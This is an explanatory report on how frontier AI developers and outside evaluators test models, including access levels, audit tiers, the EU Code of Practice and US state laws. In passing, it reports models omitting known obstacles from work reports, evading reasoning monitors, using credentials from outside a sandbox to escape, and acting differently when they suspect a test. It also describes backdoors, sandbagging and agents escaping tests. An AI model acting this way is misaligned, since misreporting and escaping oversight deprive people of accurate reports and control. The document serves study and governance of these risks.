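On most alignment evaluations, the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at getting past systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI found that both models were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests.

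The settings for these tests depend on their purpose. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI said that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. It runs safety evaluations, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest setting in use because that setting covers the vast majority of conversations.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Like their 5.1 predecessors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

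For biology, Anthropic ran an exercise similar to a human uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Experts used Mythos 5.2 on research tasks, including one on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage task, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without Mythos would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work from an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5.

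These figures are opinions, so they are weaker evidence than results from a group that had actually worked without the model. Other findings were less worrying. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Mythos also scored close to the maximum on ExploitBench and solved 341 of 869 challenges on ExploitGym, a larger test that OpenAI also uses. Anthropic still judged the model to be below its higher cyber tier,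 which covers models that can run whole operations autonomously while developing new attack methods and adapting to keep their access.

OpenAI rates its latest models Critical and Anthropic puts Mythos below its own upper tier, although the companies use several of the same tests. Both ratings could be right because the companies define their thresholds differently, but nobody can tell from the ratings which company's model is more dangerous.

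Anthropic's alignment tests included more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. In most scenarios the model could complete the task only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The improvement is large, but outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also contained suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It therefore also relied on monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) and outside tests. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release.

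Anthropic rated the alignment risk as low. It had rated the risk from Fable 5, released in June, as very low, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5. The company generally starts from its argument for the previous model and asks which parts the new model has weakened. For Mythos 5.2, it found that the model's greater ability to act covertly had weakened some of its claims, but concluded that the others were enough. Because new models arrive every couple of months, thezvi accepted that Anthropic may have to work this way, but worried that it could rely on an old argument for too long by dismissing each small change.

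### The other developers

Google DeepMind tests for a similar range of dangers. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a model the company has since replaced, lists four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The company also has an exploratory approach to misalignment.

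Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to protocols for detecting dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle, not only in the final version before launch. The response to a bad result is less clear. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside the company can halt a deployment independently of its executives.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, together with capability assessments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cybersecurity and for manipulation. AI research is missing. The Future of Life Institute listed this as a gap and also found no procedure at xAI that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. A test can then be accurate and still have no effect on the release.

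Meta has published a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark, one of the documents that *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta for describing in more detail how it identifies risks and paying outsiders to report bugs that could contribute to a catastrophe. It also advised Meta to make its thresholds measurable and set up audits of its framework.

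Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, had not published a safety framework when the institute assessed them. Without one, outsiders cannot know in advance which test result would lead either company to hold a model back. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency toward misaligned behaviour. The institute did not grade Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models.

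### Do developers grade their own work?

An obvious objection to developer-led testing is that developers grade their own work. A company's own employees design the test, run it and interpret the score, and the company loses money if the test delays the release of a model it has spent heavily on.

Developers can point to test results that went against their commercial interest. OpenAI delayed and restricted Astra because of its own tests, although Irregular's results were less alarming. Restricting access to a product is an expensive way to advertise it, which weakens the possible objection that a company also promotes its model by calling it dangerously capable.

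They can also reply, as the Forum does, that outsiders are there to catch their mistakes. Outside testers caught one in GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received several versions before release, including one without the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse and one with no biological safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. The classifiers blocked these requests in the full product, so users would not have received help, but the model's own refusals, the other layer of protection, had mostly failed. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test.

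Developer-led testing worked here as the Forum intends. The outsiders found a problem that OpenAI had either missed or not yet corrected, and OpenAI had the model and could fix it within days. But this depended on OpenAI choosing to invite SecureBio and giving it a version with the classifiers off, because a tester who had seen only the finished product would have found nothing wrong.

The reply is less convincing when the dispute is about what a result means. One of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research is its models doubling the pace of the company's progress. When it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not believe internal use of the model had done this. thezvi objected that the central estimate was a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so Anthropic could not exclude a doubling.

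The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, in an update to its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, which the policy also counts, so the disclosure is compatible with its earlier statement to customers.

METR's outside review could not settle the question. METR had tested an earlier version of the model, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Some of its evidence came from Anthropic, including a report that the model solved most of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research, but was uncertain even about that.

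Publishing more scores would help only if companies also explained in advance what the scores would have to be. After reading the biology and cybersecurity results for Mythos 5.2, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision on biology but could not work out what result would have changed the company's mind in either area. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* says a serious system card should let an outside reader follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Readers can follow OpenAI's cybersecurity assessment of Astra up to the internal report on safeguards. With Anthropic's thresholds, they get stuck earlier, at the step from the score to the claim.

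### How the companies compare

The table compares the assessments of four developers. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic describe models released in November 2026, and the entries for the other two describe older models.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic: Mythos 5.2 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro | xAI: Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Prediction tasks, simulated laboratory work, probing by experts | Timed research exercise with experts | Covered, along with radiological and nuclear risks | Covered, along with radiological and nuclear risks |
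| Cybersecurity | Tests for the Critical threshold; outside tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute | Benchmarks for finding and exploiting flaws | Covered | Covered |
| AI research | Debugging, writing fast code, training and improving models | Internal research tasks; estimates of how much the model speeds up research | Covered | No results |
| Alignment | Tests of agents at work and of whether the model can evade monitoring | Sandbox scenarios, transcript reviews, interpretability | Exploratory approach | Tests related to loss of control |
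| Versions that outsiders tested | Early and launch-candidate versions, with and without biological safeguards | An earlier version, in METR's case | – | – |
| Effect on release | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and AI research; more monitoring and tighter access | No higher threshold reached at launch; one restricted and one general release | Unclear who can halt a deployment | No procedure linking thresholds to deployment |

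In the Summer 2026 edition of its index, published in July, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on how they assess risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Meta received a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer Z.ai and the French developer Mistral all failed.

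The institute based the grades on model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a company survey, which five companies answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance graded each company against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. The Risk Assessment grade is based only on tests a company has already run on its current flagship model, not on promises.

The experts considered six indicators. Three cover internal testing: which dangerous capabilities a company tests for, how hard it tries to bring them out, and whether it runs human uplift trials. The other three cover independent review of those tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. A developer that tests thoroughly on its own but involves few outsiders will therefore get a mediocre grade. Someone who agrees with the Frontier Model Forum might consider that unfair,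 though the experts chose their own weights for the indicators.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. At least one of its criticisms is now out of date. It advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving employees broad access to a model, and a few months later OpenAI introduced such a check for Astra.

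## The case for independent evaluators with deep access

Many researchers outside the companies think the public should not have to take a developer's word for what its tests found, though they accept that developers know their own models best. In their view, others should rely on a result only if the tester does not answer to the developer and can examine information that the developer keeps from the public. An independent tester who can use only the public product sees too little, and the company's own staff, who can see everything, have an interest in the outcome.

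Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is one of the best-known advocates of independent evaluation. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He also led *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work.

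### Why outsiders, and why deep access

Brundage and colleagues argue that the cost of delaying a product pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. This pressure can affect honest people too, because members of a close-knit team tend to keep doubts to themselves and explain away warnings. In a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that when companies write and grade their own tests, the results can be biased and may not hold in other settings.

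OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra shows that a company can report a result that costs it money. But outsiders see only the results that companies choose to report, so they cannot tell how often companies miss or play down a bad result.

Independence does not help much if the tester cannot examine the model closely. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, are most concerned about false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. Outside testers usually get only black-box access, meaning they can send prompts and read outputs. They can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so the result depends heavily on which ones they choose. Black-box tests are also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour. If a model writes sabotaged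 code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, it will pass every test that leaves out the phrase.

The Future of Life Institute likewise argues that evaluators can detect some large-scale risks only with access to a model's weights and the infrastructure it runs on. The experimental evidence comes mainly from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers who altered the internal workings of such models found harmful abilities that prompting had missed. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tested a closed model with full internal access. Similar benefits are reasonable to expect, but nobody had measured them.

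Insurers, investors, business customers and governments have to rely on models they cannot check. Developers cannot publish everything, since some details would help competitors or attackers and many take an expert to interpret. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by examining a company's private books and publishing a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI, partly because some insurers exclude AI-related harms that they cannot assess. Independent audits could also help careful developers, because a careless competitor can currently make the same safety claims at lower cost.

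### What a tester can see: AL1 to AL3

"Access" can refer to what a tester can do with the model, what the developer tells the tester about it, or how long the tester has. Charnock and colleagues combine all three into access levels, partly to help specify the "appropriate" access that an EU code of practice calls for.

At AL1, testers have black-box access to more than the public product. They can query several checkpoints and a helpful-only version, read the model's reasoning, and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. The developer supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), an outline of the training data and details of the safeguards. Testers get at least 20 business days.

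If a model gives a useless answer to a question about growing a virus, a tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Access to the model's reasoning or to the helpful-only version might settle the question. The tester may also learn very little about the developer's own tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5, for example, OpenAI attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

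AL2 adds grey-box access, which is a limited view of the model's internals. Testers can fine-tune the model on their own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training suppressed. They can also read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text.

Log-probabilities help testers find rare answers. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts, a tester who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing it. A tester who already knows the answer can have the model score that text and read its probability. This matters because an attacker who can try thousands of times would eventually get the answer.

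At AL3, testers get white-box access and more than 20 business days. They can see the model's activations, its internal signals as it processes text, and can retrain it toward any objective they choose. A tester could train a probe, a simple detector that reads activations, to recognise when the model is failing on purpose, or sandbagging. This might work even if every answer looked like a genuine mistake. The developer also hands over its full internal reports and test transcripts, so testers can check whether it left out unfavourable runs.

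A developer can compensate for some limits on one kind of access by providing another kind. When time is short, for example, log-probabilities let testers get precise results from fewer samples. But documents about the training data are a poor substitute for looking inside the model for a backdoor, and testers need time to use white-box access.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They consider AL2 clearly feasible because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. But this scheme has the same weakness as the Frontier Model Forum's, because a developer that underestimates its model would give outsiders too little access to correct the mistake.

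### What an auditor can conclude: AAL-1 to AAL-4

A tester with AL3 access to one model could still know nothing about a more dangerous model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor must take on trust.

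| Level | What the audit involves | Example of a conclusion | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions; some internal information | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
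| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | Records of computing use show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
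| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor largely believes what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests, interviews staff to find out whether they follow the written policy, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers are using. This would catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a determined fraud.

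AAL-3 depends on compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips were used for. A large secret training run would show up as computing time the company could not explain. AAL-4 is for cases where even a very suspicious party must be able to rely on the result, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They were much less sure about the upper two levels, which they thought might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They called their cost estimates very uncertain.

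The two scales do not match exactly. Brundage and colleagues include logits, the raw scores behind log-probabilities, at their lowest level, while Charnock and colleagues count them as grey-box access. A developer that promises "level 2" access would have to say which scale it means.

### AEF-1 and the September 2026 letter

Neither scale by itself makes a tester independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that METR, SecureBio, AVERI, RAND and four other organisations founded in December 2025, has tried to define independence in its AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025).

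SecureBio, which helped write the AEF-1 standard, has explained how it applies the standard to its own work. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and reports publicly if its access was inadequate. It discloses its funding, chooses its own methods and controls its own analysis. It publishes enough detail for readers to interpret the results, except where that would reveal hazardous information or protected intellectual property.

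In September 2026 the heads of several frontier developers called for embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies. The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. Developers may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
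2. Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators must be open about their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They must be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need confidence that their funding will continue.
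5. Evaluators must have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Developers may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition, that a developer give outsiders the same systems as its own risk team, is easier to check than AEF-1's requirement of "sufficient" access, because people can disagree about what is sufficient.

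Several signatories know from experience what evaluators lack, but they also lead organisations, including Transluce, FAR.AI and AVERI, that would gain work if developers accepted the conditions. The conditions would also restrict these organisations, since an evaluator with other significant business with a developer would not qualify.

### Who pays

Most contracts already rule out payment that depends on the result. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by models, explains how it handles fees in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It generally charges developers the market rate, and it refuses contingent payment and any grants or investments from companies it tests or expects to test. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other engagements.

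But even with a fixed fee, an evaluator may want to be hired again. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so ratings stopped reflecting risk. AI evaluators may be even more exposed to this pressure because many are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. In other fields, auditors worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator that serves only a handful of frontier developers would find it hard to stay below that share.

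Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator. The fund would reserve money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The United States already funds its overseer of company auditors through compulsory fees. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to replenish the trust.

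Insurers could also pay for evaluations, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues did not recommend any one funding model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Individual testers can also have conflicts of interest. Under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would apply a strict ban only to lead auditors and let others take part if they disclose their shares, because so many experts own some. Former employees of private companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

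Selling shares would not remove every bias. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, and may therefore overlook the same things. Embedding several organisations, as the Forum's letter proposes, would help only if their staff came from different circles.

### Who controls the report

Developers usually require evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements. The letter's signatories want to narrow these agreements and would let developers redact findings only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. They also want a time limit on redaction, so that a developer cannot delay a report indefinitely.

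A company could still claim that an embarrassing score is intellectual property. SecureBio lets developers see a draft and point out confidential business information, but does not let them hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If it redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions, so readers can know whether something important is missing without seeing the confidential information.

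A developer can also influence a report by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding, so that companies gain nothing by refusing access. They would also have an arbitrator make the final decision in disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing in advance on how to store and review evaluators' notes, but warns that too much control by the developer could undermine the assessment's independence.

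### Protection for testers

A developer can punish an evaluator most easily by not inviting it back. The letter's fourth condition would be hard to enforce in such cases, because the developer could always say that it needed different expertise. A common fund would protect evaluators better, because the developer would no longer choose its evaluators.

Researchers who test models without an invitation may lose their accounts or face legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Someone looking for a jailbreak to report sends much the same prompts as someone who wants to use it.

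Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Testers would qualify only if they disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. The protection would also cover auditors, who might otherwise refuse to audit the riskiest models for fear that a company would sue over a damaging report. Lawmakers would have to word the rule carefully, or it could leave neither the developer nor the auditor liable when a model causes harm. Developers could start without a new law by promising not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who report security flaws.

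### The costs of letting outsiders in

Deep access can expose a company's secrets. A tester can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and someone with white-box access might be able to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who work for several developers could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that testers can work on site under supervision, or through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Temporary accounts and activity logs would limit the damage one person could do. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) also combines deep access with layers of defence against insiders and hackers.

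This reply is convincing for AL2, where testers need only limited information from the model. It is less convincing for AL3, because much of it relies on comparisons with other industries and a company cannot recall stolen weights. Security measures can also weaken independence, since a developer that logs everything a tester does can learn the test questions. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of hardware, could hide the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use.

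Evaluators may also learn information that malicious people could misuse. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked transcript might contain details about pathogens. Developers can restrict the most sensitive material to evaluators with strong security. Apollo shares sensitive information with as few of its staff as practical.

Outside tests also take up employees' time, because someone has to set up access and answer questions. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce this work. A harder problem is that the developer may change the model during a 20-day evaluation and release a version the outside evaluators never tested. The evaluators would then need to repeat at least some tests on the final version.

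The shortage of evaluators may be the most serious constraint. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff for this work. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, and Apollo had about 15 to 20. These organisations could not have met demand if every developer had asked for the highest assurance level. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, letting a lead auditor hire specialists, and accrediting evaluators to maintain quality. But Kalkar and colleagues note that no institution yet accredits AI evaluators, so customers have little way to tell good evaluators from bad ones.

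Outside evaluators are scarce, which supports the Frontier Model Forum's preference for using them selectively. Kalkar and colleagues agree that many AI systems do not need an outside assessment, but they would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems do, so that a developer could not exempt its own model.

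## The case for testing required or run by governments

Without new laws, developers can decline most of what advocates of independent evaluation ask for. Some people therefore think that the law should require testing, or that governments should test the models themselves. Their main argument is that competition gives every company a reason to cut back its tests, even if it would prefer the whole industry to test thoroughly. A company that spends an extra month on testing loses a month of sales to a rival that does not. A law can impose the same delay on every company.

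According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which fits this argument. State legislators have relied on a milder version of it. In AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or incomplete to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding. Uneven reporting is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, but a government needs a further reason to run its own tests, such as doubt about whether the reports are accurate.

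### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. It places extra duties on those whose models have "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. The Act does not explain in detail how to test these models, so the Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to provide that detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with binding rules. A developer that does not sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

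According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for these models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories run light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They must also complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

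Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the standard for evaluations in the full assessment. The first part of that standard is rigour, which the Code divides into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is accurate for the test setting. Developers can support this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. OpenAI's worry that Astra had already been exposed to the answers to ExploitBench concerned internal validity. A result has external validity if it is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so a developer might document how its simulated network differs from a real one. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

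The next requirement concerns elicitation, which the White House and Seoul commitments left out. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance that testers miss an ability or that the model hides it. They must put in at least as much effort as the attackers they are worried about could, and test the model in the way people are likely to use it. A developer that expects customers to run its model as a coding agent with terminal access, for example, cannot rely on tests of the bare chatbot.

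Signatories must also test their safeguards, including against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning meant to remove them. The more a release decision depends on a safeguard, the more thorough these tests must be.

Appendix 3 then covers what the testers need, whether they work for the developer or outside it:

- **Expertise.** Teams need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A PhD or three years of relevant work would be an indication of this.
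- **Resources.** They need enough computing power for long runs and repeat runs, enough staff, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.
- **Information.** This includes the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Access.** Testers should get "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's activations, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
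- **Time.** They need long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods.

In principle, the access could reach AL3, the highest level that Charnock and colleagues describe. But a developer can argue that a particular test does not need it, or that it would endanger the model's security. The 20 days are also an example, so a developer could allow ten and try to justify it. The Code does require each developer to report to the Commission's AI Office on the access and resources it gave testers, so the regulator can at least see these choices.

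The last requirement is that independent external evaluators test the model in addition to the developer's own teams. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. The Code does not specify what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent. It does bar developers from storing or analysing the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, which should stop them from learning the test questions.

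The Code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the full process or that was on the market before the Code's publication. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on a set of quick benchmarks, and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Developers judge this themselves, but a new flagship that beats its predecessor on the benchmarks would normally not qualify, so the exemption is more useful for smaller models.

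The other exception applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, developers may often genuinely qualify for this exception.

The Code also provides a limited version of the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release. They must not retaliate against people who test in good faith and follow rules on matters such as sensitive data and responsible disclosure.

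After a bad result, signatories may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They write their own criteria for this, but these must include measurable risk tiers, at least one of which none of their models has reached. The report explaining the decision must contain five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a justification if no outsider tested the model. It is due by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 days later. The AI Office can therefore check the developer's reasoning but does not approve the release.

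### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, evaluating models, and restricting or recalling them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission may run evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to run them. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may first gather information through a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If that is not enough, it can then request access to the model under the rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

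Under this regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It can ask for everything the developer's employees can use. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked developers to give embedded evaluators similar access voluntarily. The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests, to the extent needed to keep them confidential.

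Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best-qualified evaluators, including METR and Apollo, work with developers regularly. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between an experienced evaluator and a more independent one.

The draft access rules were controversial. *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, called the proposed access unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". The Future of Life Institute supported the broad powers because they would help the EU examine models and hold companies to account. The adopted text requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's aims and each decision to specify the means, conditions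 and time limit. But the list of things the Commission may ask for is still open-ended, so how intrusive an evaluation is will depend on each decision.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the developer appears to have broken the Act, so an alarming test score would not be enough by itself. The Commission has had little time to use these powers, although Reuters reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had escaped from tests.

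### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. The laws' main duties apply to companies that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

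California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess dangerous capabilities and use third parties. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of any third-party involvement. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which the public would otherwise be unlikely to hear about.

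The law requires a company to follow its own framework, so the state can enforce promises that were voluntary when the company wrote them. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prescribe any particular test, and a company could apparently comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before it passed the bill.

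New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). After amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, its evaluation duties are almost identical to California's. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

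The original New York bill would have required developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended law does not require this, so a developer can comply with a summary that nobody outside the company could use to repeat the test.

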